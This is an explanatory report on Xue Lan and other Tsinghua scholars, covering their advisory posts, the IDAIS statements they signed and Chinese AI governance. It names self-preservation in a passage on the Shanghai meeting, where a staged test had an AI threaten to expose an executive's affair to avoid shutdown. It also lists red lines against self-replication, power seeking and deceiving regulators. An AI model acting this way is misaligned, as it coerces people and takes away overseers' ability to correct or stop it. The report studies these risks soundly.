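# Xue Lan and Tsinghua policy scholars on catastrophic AI risk and global AI governance

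## Who are Xue Lan and the Tsinghua scholars of AI governance?

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a Chinese public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and chairs the national expert committee that advises on how China should govern artificial intelligence. He and several Tsinghua colleagues have signed international warnings about the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. They also work close to a government that wants AI to drive economic growth.

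Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, whether it happens because people misuse AI or because an AI system escapes control. Existential risk is the narrower risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the ability to direct its future.

### Xue's training and research

Xue earned his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. From 2000 to 2018 he helped run its School of Public Policy and Management, eventually as dean. He studies public management, science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance, according to his college biography, Tsinghua University's *薛 澜*, and does not build AI models. At a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill in April 2026, he described himself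 as a lifelong student of science and technology policy, according to the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

Xue's policy training shows in how he argues. In a 2026 speech, which the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology translated as *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he attacked the belief that better models will bring social progress on their own. His main example was the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were a novelty for the rich. Then Ford cut the price from $850 to $300, governments built roads, and filling stations, car loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic law followed. The car became a system of transport only once all of that was in place, and after the Second World War it remade American cities. Xue suggested that today's language models may be comparable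 to the early engines.

He also gave an example from his own fieldwork. Officials at the California Public Utilities Commission once told him that driverless trucks were technically ready for long motorway routes, but that they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions objected. On this view, AI still lacks, among other things, rules on who pays when a system fails, auditing and certification, and public trust. Most of the speech is about making AI useful, and he treats safety as one part of the institutions needed for that. Someone who thinks this way will probably look for the causes of an AI disaster in weak institutions as much as in faulty code.

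Xue holds two deanships at Tsinghua. *专访薛澜* (2026), an interview in the business daily 21st Century Business Herald (21世纪经济报道), listed both as current on 20 November 2026. One is at Schwarzman College, which runs a master's programme that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The post gives Xue international contacts and a public platform, but no say over AI policy.

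Xue's other deanship, at I-AIIG, is more closely related to AI governance. The institute makes recommendations on Chinese AI rules, studies other countries' rules and holds an annual international forum, which met in Melbourne in 2025. Its website reflects broad interests, with a report on a visit to a robotics company and reposted interviews in which the British computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of disaster if governments fail to regulate AI. As dean, Xue can steer research and bring people together, but companies and ministries do not have to follow the institute's recommendations.

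### His posts near government

Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to a biography that the University of Hong Kong (HKU) posted for a 2026 conference. The title is easy to confuse in English with "state councillor", a far more powerful position. State councillors belong to the cabinet and, together with the vice premiers, assist the premier. Under the work rules that the State Council (2013) adopted, major matters must go to one of two cabinet meetings, both chaired by the premier. A counsellor gives advice but is not a member of the cabinet.

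Regional rules give some idea of the terms on which government counsellors serve. Inner Mongolia's *内蒙古自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法* (2019) applies the national regulation on counsellors. The head of the regional government appoints them, mainly from outside the Communist Party, though experts who are Party members also qualify. Candidates need scholarly standing and a public reputation, and they must support the Party's leadership. They start between the ages of 55 and 65 and leave by 70. According to the People's Government of Beijing Municipality, the city's counsellors' office follows the Party leadership's policies on counselling. Terms for national counsellors may differ in detail, but they probably also give respected outsiders a formal channel to the government in return for accepting the Party's authority.

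Xue's post most directly related to AI is chair of the National Expert Committee on New Generation AI Governance, which he held in July 2026 (Fudan University, *Xue Lan*, 2026). The committee dates from 2019 and sits under the Ministry of Science and Technology. It issued general principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, and it works mainly through persuasion. A year after the principles came out, Xue said that more AI companies had written internal policies based on them, but that firms needed to do more, especially on users' privacy (Dou, *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*, 2020). As chair, he can shape the vocabulary of Chinese AI policy, but ministries and legislators decide whether a principle becomes a binding rule.

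Titles like these can also suggest more activity than there is. In 2017 Xue joined a separate body, the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, as one of its two professors. Another member said its job was to give the government strategic guidance, particularly on building up the AI industry. In *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese press reports of only two events that the whole committee attended, in November 2017 and February 2019. The committee may have done more that the press didn't report. Singer and colleagues call Xue "an important external adviser" to the State Council, meaning that he advises it from outside.

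### The colleagues

Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister who also served as ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines and chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to the author's note to her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She was the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank that opened in November 2018. Her current title is unclear. An October 2026 CISS notice lists her as director, but the centre's staff list has Da Wei, a specialist on the United States, in that post.

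CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Diplomats call these "Track 2" meetings. The participants are not negotiating for their governments, so they can try out ideas that officials could not yet propose. Xue is a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings and sits on CISS's academic committee.

Xiao Qian connects the two Tsinghua centres more directly, as deputy director of CISS and vice dean of I-AIIG. She was a diplomat from 2003 to 2014, with postings in Russia and Britain, and in 2015 joined the staff of the legislature's foreign affairs committee, which Fu chaired either then or earlier. According to CISS's *XIAO Qian*, she came to Tsinghua in January 2019, helped to establish both centres, and now also runs the university's international office. She and Fu add experience of negotiating with foreign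 governments to Xue's theories of regulation.

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Graduates of the undergraduate programme named after him have founded leading Chinese AI companies or joined them as researchers. As of June 2025 he led two Tsinghua bodies, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI. He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists agree joint statements on extreme risks. Singer and colleagues rank him among the most outspoken people in China on these risks. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his scientific work in a letter, which may have given him more freedom to speak.

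Zhang Ya-Qin, also a computer scientist, was president of the search company Baidu before he came to Tsinghua. He was a senior adviser to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a survey of the evidence on advanced AI.

Liang Zheng, vice dean of I-AIIG, speaks more often about applications. He has said that people in China define AI as a means of improving existing industries such as healthcare, energy and farming. He led the institute's visit to the robotics company in April 2026.

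Zeng Yi, who often appears beside Xue and is sometimes mistaken for a Tsinghua colleague, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. His link to Xue is the expert committee, which he has belonged to since 2019, according to *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from his research group, BrainCog. He also spoke on the Sanders panel.

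### How scholars reach policymakers

Singer and colleagues explain that academics are often the main carriers of policy ideas in China's system. They supply technical knowledge, report on what foreigners think, and in some cases advise senior leaders personally. They do much of this in writing. Da Wei, the CISS director, has written "hundreds of policy papers" for the government and only dozens of academic articles, according to his Tsinghua University profile. Outsiders seldom see such papers, so it is hard to trace a policy to the professor who first suggested it.

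On 18 May 2026, Xiao Qian chaired a seminar on frontier AI risks and possible cooperation with the United States. Three days earlier, Donald Trump had ended a state visit to Beijing during which he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. According to CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026), the guests included scholars from the army's National Defense University and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Seminars like this bring concerns about AI to people whose own reports go to the military and the ministries, though it is unclear whether anyone acts on them.

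Improving foreigners' understanding of Chinese policy is also part of CISS's purpose, according to the directory On Think Tanks. When its AI researchers went to New York in September 2026, they explained China's positions as well as discussing cooperation. A foreigner who talks to these scholars therefore hears both analysis and advocacy from the same person.

Tsinghua is the natural place for this work because it is China's leading university for science and engineering, has had American ties since its founding, and educated many of the country's technical elite. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. In October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang discussed AI governance with the Tsinghua business school's advisory board, which Tim Cook chairs, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier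 discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). The meeting is evidence that the university has access to senior leaders, but not that Xue does.

This access comes with political constraints. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee heads the management committee at CISS. The university has long accepted a duty to the state. A Chinese article that the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) published in translation described Tsinghua as "duty bound" to serve the country's strategy of becoming an AI superpower.

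Xue's public statements fit these conditions. In July 2026 he told *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that the most concerning type of AI risk was loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. In the same interview, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he praised Xi's "vision and foresight". In an essay published in October, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), Xue presents Xi's proposals as a complete answer to the world's concerns and accuses technologically leading countries of passing off a technology blockade as governance. But he also calls the lack of shared safety tests a question of survival, now that frontier models can find serious software flaws at scale on their own.

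The praise is weak evidence of what Xue believes, since a scholar in his position could hardly leave it out. What he emphasizes is better evidence, but it is not decisive, because keeping AI under human control is also official policy. He has some room to criticize. In Washington he said that China's own regulatory system "still has weaknesses and problems", though he did not name an official or a decision.

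### The word *anquan*

Translation is another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and translators often write "safety/security". Xue's expert committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) issued principles that group *anquan* with robustness, resistance to interference and the ability to keep a system under control, which engineers would call safety. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also requires *anquan* assessments, which mainly check that a model will not produce politically sensitive content. In the Chinese name of CISS, the word means the security of states.

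The Party leadership is sometimes ambiguous too. In July 2024 it set the goal of a system for supervising AI *anquan* but did not specify which risks it had in mind, so loyal officials could interpret the goal in different ways. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior provincial official then wrote in *People's Daily* that meeting the goal required research on frontier safety technology and on controlling general-purpose models.

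Xue uses *anquan* in both senses in the October essay. He asks countries to recognise one another's *anquan* tests of AI models, and he objects to governments that stretch the idea of national *anquan* to justify trade barriers. Chinese readers can tell the two senses apart from the context, but readers of an English translation may see "safety" in one sentence and "security" in the next without learning that both translate the same word.

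## What have they said and signed about catastrophic risk?

The word *anquan* is less ambiguous in the statements that the Tsinghua scholars have signed with Western scientists, because the signatories specify the harms they fear. Five of these statements came from the IDAIS meetings. Some of the same people also wrote a paper in *Science* and signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task.

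Yao has signed all seven texts. For the first four IDAIS meetings, the table follows the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice meeting but is missing from its list, although a separate IDAIS participants page lists him as a signatory.

| Text | Yao | Zhang Ya-Qin | Xue | Fu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
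| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Lists differ | Yes | Yes |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence call, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Zeng Yi | Unclear |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

### The joint texts

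The first IDAIS meeting took place near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its participants stated that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" (IDAIS 2023). They feared that terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They also warned that even systems that did what their designers wanted could destabilize existing institutions.

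The signatories asked governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require outside audits. They also wanted red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed one, and all its copies. The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

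The Oxford group left the red lines blank. Five months later the Beijing group filled them in, with IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication and improvement.** No system should copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
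- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

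Regulators would have a lot to decide when applying words like "unduly" and "substantially." The signatories knew nobody could yet test for all of this, and asked for better methods before the danger became real. They put the burden of proof on developers. To make governments cooperate, they suggested that countries lose access to global markets if their rules failed an international audit.

The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed. The consultancy Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that neither had voiced major concerns about frontier AI before and that the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

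Xue co-wrote the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and prominent Western researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that human extinction was a possible result. An earlier version from October 2023 already demanded that a third of research budgets go to safety. It also asked governments to make companies legally liable for harms from frontier AI that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented (Insurance Journal, 2023).

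The *Science* paper proposes that governments set strict requirements in advance and tie them to particular AI capabilities. The requirements would automatically take effect if progress were fast and relax if it slowed. This avoids having to agree now on how quickly AI will advance. The paper also calls for governments to be ready to halt development if a system shows worrying capabilities.

In Venice, the IDAIS participants turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes only limited testing for models of modest ability. Once a model's capabilities passed an "early-warning threshold", its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could forbid further training until independent experts had approved the safety case. The signatories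 argued that tests can reveal a danger but cannot guarantee that a system is safe.

They also wanted research into ways for one state to check another's claims, possibly through mechanisms built into AI chips. Instead of the earlier demand for a third of research budgets, they asked for international safety funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

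At the Shanghai meeting, which dealt with deception, participants said that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who signed the statement, later described an experiment in which a system behaved this way, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Researchers let an AI system learn that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. It searched the company's email, found that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. A staged test like this shows that a system can behave badly, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The Shanghai group wanted compulsory safety evaluations, an international body to coordinate red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on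 systems that are safe by design.

The call to ban superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that Tegmark heads. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and strong public support for building it. The ban wouldn't cover today's models, and nobody has specified who would decide whether the two conditions had been met.

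Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed the call, as Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported. The evidence that Xue signed is second-hand. On Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026, Zeng Yi named Xue and himself among the colleagues behind the call. Xue spoke a few minutes later and did not correct him, so Zeng was probably right.

The London participants, who met in April 2026, were concerned with people misusing AI. They predicted that criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They said that some damage was now likely and that biological attacks might follow. They wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, under which dangerous capabilities would trigger testing and a delayed release. Delay matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and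 run, because a developer cannot take them back. They also asked governments to make companies that synthesize DNA screen their orders. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories.

By then, the signatories were describing AI that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. This capability is close to the red line on cyberattacks that the Beijing group had drawn only two years earlier, and arguably crosses it.

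The time frames the signatories gave also changed. In Oxford they spoke of the coming decades, in Venice of risks that could arrive "at any time", and in London of the next year. These aren't quite comparable, since the Oxford group meant existential risk and the London group meant cyberattacks. The London participants mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the risks still ahead, and did not use the word "existential".

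Xue, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are also on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agreement on what safety researchers should work on, including how to keep AI systems interruptible. Euronews (2025) reported that when the first edition came out in May 2025, Xue called it "a promising sign" of global commitment to safer AI.

### What Xue says himself

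Xue's own statements are milder than most of what he has signed. His clearest account of the dangers is in a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology translated. He divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, by which he meant AI's effects on different parts of society. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear, while systemic risk was only starting to, because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale. He finds loss of control the most concerning, which is a little surprising because systemic risk is much closer to his own field.

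Xue did not explain the ranking directly, but he returned to the subject at the end of the interview. He said AI might begin to improve itself repeatedly without human engineers, and then nobody could know how capable it would become. He called this a stage "that must be avoided". His concern applies even if the AI is not hostile, because people would no longer know what they were dealing with.

Xue's position is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told the Sanders panel that leading companies already used AI to write almost all of their code and were trying to automate the rest of AI research. If Krueger is right, these companies are deliberately heading for something very like the stage Xue wants to avoid.

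In the same interview, Xue said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue responded by describing self-improvement and never said whether he supported a pause.

Xue had a more obvious opportunity to talk about extinction on Sanders's panel, held in Washington on the evening of 29 April 2026. He and Zeng joined from China, where it was already 30 April. Sanders first asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Tegmark thought the risk was probably a lot higher if companies went ahead unregulated, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acted. Zeng gave no number but agreed that there was no scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe.

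Sanders asked Xue a different question: whether the world had come together effectively to deal with the threat. Xue said countries had been trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem (rules lag behind the technology they are meant to govern) and geopolitics. Later he described China's approach, known as agile governance, and suggested work the United States and China could do together.

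He did not mention loss of control in any of his answers. The one scenario he called "frightening" was a world in which a few countries and companies have the most powerful AI and everyone else has nothing. Nobody asked him about extinction, so his silence is weak evidence that he doubts the danger. But the event was about existential risk, and the strongest word he used there was about inequality.

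Xue's own institute, I-AIIG, made the event sound more dramatic. In its *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), all four speakers issue a "joint warning" and agree that people may be underestimating the risk of uncontrollable AI. That is a fair summary of Tegmark and Krueger, but Xue said nothing so strong. The institute's transcript also differs slightly from Pekingnology's, in which Xue called AI a change that "we must learn how to cope with". In the institute's version, people must learn to "embrace" it. The institute may have worked from his prepared notes.

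Xue gave no probability of catastrophe in the interview or the panel, and he did not personally call for a pause. Yet in one paper he and his co-authors asked governments to be ready to halt AI development, and he has apparently signed a call to ban superintelligence. His position as chair of a national expert committee may partly explain this. If he demanded a pause alone, people might take it for a change in Chinese policy, whereas dozens of signatories share responsibility for a joint statement. He may also think that probabilities of catastrophe mean little, since uncertainty was the first obstacle he mentioned to Sanders.

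Signatories do not necessarily agree with every line of the statements they sign. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, both signed statements calling for a third of research budgets to go to safety. When speaking for themselves, they asked for less. Zhang Hongjiang suggested at least 10 or 15 percent, according to AI Safety in China.

### How his colleagues differ

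Yao is blunter than Xue. Sanders quoted Yao as saying that AI could pose existential risks and that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Xue tends to talk about avoiding certain stages and retaining control. The difference probably reflects their fields, since a computer scientist can predict how models will behave with more authority than a policy scholar can.

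MIRI, a US research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, groups Xue with Yao and Zeng in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* as people who have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. Xue has signed texts that express this concern, but he puts it much less starkly when he speaks for himself, a difference that foreign advocates sometimes miss.

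Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, worries about much less advanced systems. In 2022 he told a Chinese internet conference that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could reliably explain or direct neural networks. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, at the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons and was more worried about fraud with faked video and audio. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress such problems.

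The former diplomats at CISS see the danger mainly as one between states. Xiao Qian is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists, but she argued in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that China and the United States must not become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk". AI systems are opaque and change quickly, so neither government can easily verify what the other intends, and each may misjudge the other even if both fully understand the technical dangers. She does not expect the two countries to trust each other, and would settle for limited cooperation that makes miscalculation less likely.

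Fu signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Most signatories listed a post or an institution, but she gave only her name. This puts some distance between the statements and the government she used to represent, though Chinese officials would know who she is.

### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

A sceptic could argue that these scholars talk about catastrophe to make China look responsible abroad, or to encourage Americans to slow down. If so, they should sound more worried in English than in Chinese.

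Xue has tended to speak more openly about loss of control in Chinese than in English. In March 2024, just over a week after the Beijing meeting, he told the Chinese magazine *China Newsweek* that countries had an obvious common interest in preventing it. He compared the rules he had in mind to those for civil aviation, where every country accepts the same safety standards. He also called for a ban on military uses of AI and for measures to stop artificial general intelligence from escaping human control. AI Safety in China considered these and other remarks he made that month probably his strongest public statements on the subject up to then. His 2026 warning about self-improvement also appeared in Chinese, in the Party's newspaper. He did not mention loss of control when he spoke in English to an American senator.

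The London statement allows a more direct comparison, because Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published it in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Some damage from cyberattacks is "likely" in the English text and "hard to avoid" (难以避免) in the Chinese. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The different numbers may be a translation error, but the Chinese version does not tone down the danger to human life.

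After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, IDAIS participants also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives, which suggests that the message was not meant only for foreigners.

Logogram makes a similar argument about Zhang Bo and two scientists outside Tsinghua. Most of their warnings are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad, so they would be very poor propaganda for foreigners. Logogram does take seriously the possibility that some experts talk about AI safety to join a global circle of farsighted scientists. This is most plausible for people who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance about it. It fits Xue less well, because he has repeatedly discussed loss of control for more than two years and has proposed specific ways to govern it.

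Human control of AI is also official policy, but Xue made his March 2024 remarks four months before the Party leadership set its goal of supervising AI *anquan*. They are therefore somewhat better evidence of his sincerity than his *People's Daily* interview. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, concluded that the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks. They thought the government probably supported the association mainly to take part in global discussions. The scholars may therefore be sincere even if officials have other reasons for giving them an international platform.

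## How do they weigh extreme risks against development?

Xue thinks China can pursue growth and safety together if its regulators act early and keep correcting their rules, an approach he calls agile governance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes it as the dominant framework in Chinese academic work on governing AI. Agile governance suits mistakes that people can notice and fix, but it is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, where some mistakes may leave no chance to correct them.

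### How agile governance works

Xue starts from the pacing problem, which he explained to the podcast host Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* in June 2026. A careful government gathers evidence, consults experts and companies, and then writes comprehensive rules, but by the time it finishes, the AI it wanted to regulate has changed. Xue considers this problem worse for AI than for biotechnology, because new frontier models sometimes appear within weeks of each other and AI affects almost every part of life.

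He therefore wants regulators to act quickly, accept that their rules will be incomplete, and fill the gaps later.

He also wants regulators and companies to stop playing cat and mouse and look for risks together. In a 2024 talk, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), he said that companies may not know what worries the government and the government may not understand what a new technology can do, so each side needs the other's knowledge. Working together could lead regulators to see problems the way companies do. The Chinese state also invests in AI and buys it, and legal research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that these roles conflict with its role as regulator.

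Finally, Xue told the Sanders panel that he would avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, "except for clear danger to public interest", according to Pekingnology's transcript. How this approach would treat catastrophic risk depends on that exception, which is vague. Experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so regulators who wait for a clear danger before imposing heavy penalties may act too late.

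### From the 2019 principles to the 2023 rules

On the same panel, Xue said that China had learned by doing rather than trying to write one grand AI law. It began with general principles, then added laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, and then regulations for particular kinds of AI.

In 2019, Xue's expert committee issued eight principles, the last of which is agile governance, and also called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI. The committee went further in its 2021 ethical norms, saying that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. Human control was therefore in Chinese policy documents before ChatGPT existed, but developers did not have to demonstrate that their systems met this standard.

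Binding rules for generative AI followed in 2023. The Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other departments, took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they require a security assessment before public release, lawful and good-quality training data, and content consistent with "core socialist values". The Measures illustrate what Xue means by choosing speed over completeness, since China had still not enacted a comprehensive AI law by October 2026, although one had been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023.

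The final Measures were also looser than the draft. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, while the final version calls for effective measures to improve the data. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) describes this as a change from obligatory data requirements to guidelines. Probably no company could have met the original requirement, since language models learn from enormous amounts of text that nobody has checked. Dropping it was a reasonable correction of the kind agile governance ought to make.

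Regulators have since filled some of the gaps. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and a national standard that year set out how to assess a model before release. But the Measures apply to services for the Chinese public, so they do little to regulate what a company does with a model in its own laboratory, where a loss of control could begin. Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes.

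In his October 2026 essay, Xue criticized the European Union for postponing its obligations on high-risk AI systems until the end of 2027. He concluded that most economies retreat from regulation when it threatens their competitiveness, but did not discuss whether this applies to China.

### What the companies promised

Voluntary promises are the part of the system closest to Xue's idea of partnership. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organized by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before release and throughout their use, partly by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists commitments on risk management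 teams, data protection, secure infrastructure, more transparency and safety research.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted a strong similarity to the commitments that companies from several countries made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Seoul signatories also had to define intolerable levels of risk, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. None of the three Chinese companies that signed has published the safety framework it promised. The failure is not limited to Chinese companies, since Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty signatories broke that promise.

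A second version followed in July 2025. Tsinghua helped launch it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other institutes, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. Xue told the Sanders panel that "we organized" the companies that signed. The new text added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and five more companies joined. DeepSeek did not sign this time, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

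The signatories present safety as an aid to development. In the preamble, which the technology site ITHome printed in full, they say they want to seize a new round of development opportunities and use high-level safety to guarantee high-quality development. The association that hosted the launch is called the "Safety and Development" association in English, but its Chinese name puts development first.

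The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that Western readers misunderstand the companies' pledge, and that "safety" there means above all the political security of the Communist Party. Its main evidence is the 2025 national standard, which requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standard.

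The China Media Project also asked three approved chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised the government.

This is strong evidence about what Chinese regulators check, but weaker evidence about the pledge, which is a separate document. A company can test the same model for political content and for dangerous knowledge of biology. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, though it did not publish the results. The more serious worry is probably that a safety team with limited time will do the compulsory political tests first. A company must pass them to launch a chatbot in China, but it doesn't have to show that the chatbot is safe from catastrophic misuse. A survey by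 Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

### Slow adoption and sudden danger

Xue's interest in development is clearest in the speech, published by a Tsinghua institute on 30 July 2026, in which he compared AI to the car. He criticized people who predict artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) within two or three years and think that trillions of dollars of growth must follow. He objected to the idea that the growth would come automatically, and in Pekingnology's translation he did not offer a later date for artificial general intelligence.

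He thinks the evidence so far is disappointing. Outside a few sectors, he sees high hopes and little progress, and many companies have earned much less from AI than they expected. Years ago there were reports that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still struggle to decide who is responsible when a patient's life is at stake.

Xue therefore divides the history of AI into a first half, which was about building the technology, and a second half, which is about applying it. He sees the central task now as building the system that supports AI. Besides liability rules and audits, that system includes data centres, electricity, rules on who owns data, and companies that reorganize their work instead of adding AI to old routines. He wants people to keep the final say in teams that include AI. He says that whoever builds this system best will have a lasting competitive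 advantage, and he counts the Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI as one of China's strengths.

The argument gives officials who care mostly about growth a good reason to pay for safety, since hospitals and factories will not rely on systems they distrust. But it works only for risks customers can see. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will lose users, whereas a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that is learning to evade its developers' tests, may be just as popular as a safe one.

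In the *People's Daily* interview that month, Xue put loss of control first among AI risks. He said that a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami" and that people cannot rely on past experience to solve the new problems (Pekingnology's translation). This seems to contradict the speech, in which he used a century of experience with cars to explain what AI needs.

Xue can believe, mostly without contradiction, that the benefits of AI will arrive slowly and that its worst danger could arrive suddenly. Society may take decades to adopt a technology that improves within months. Loss of control does not depend on adoption, since an AI system that improves itself needs only a laboratory and enough computing power.

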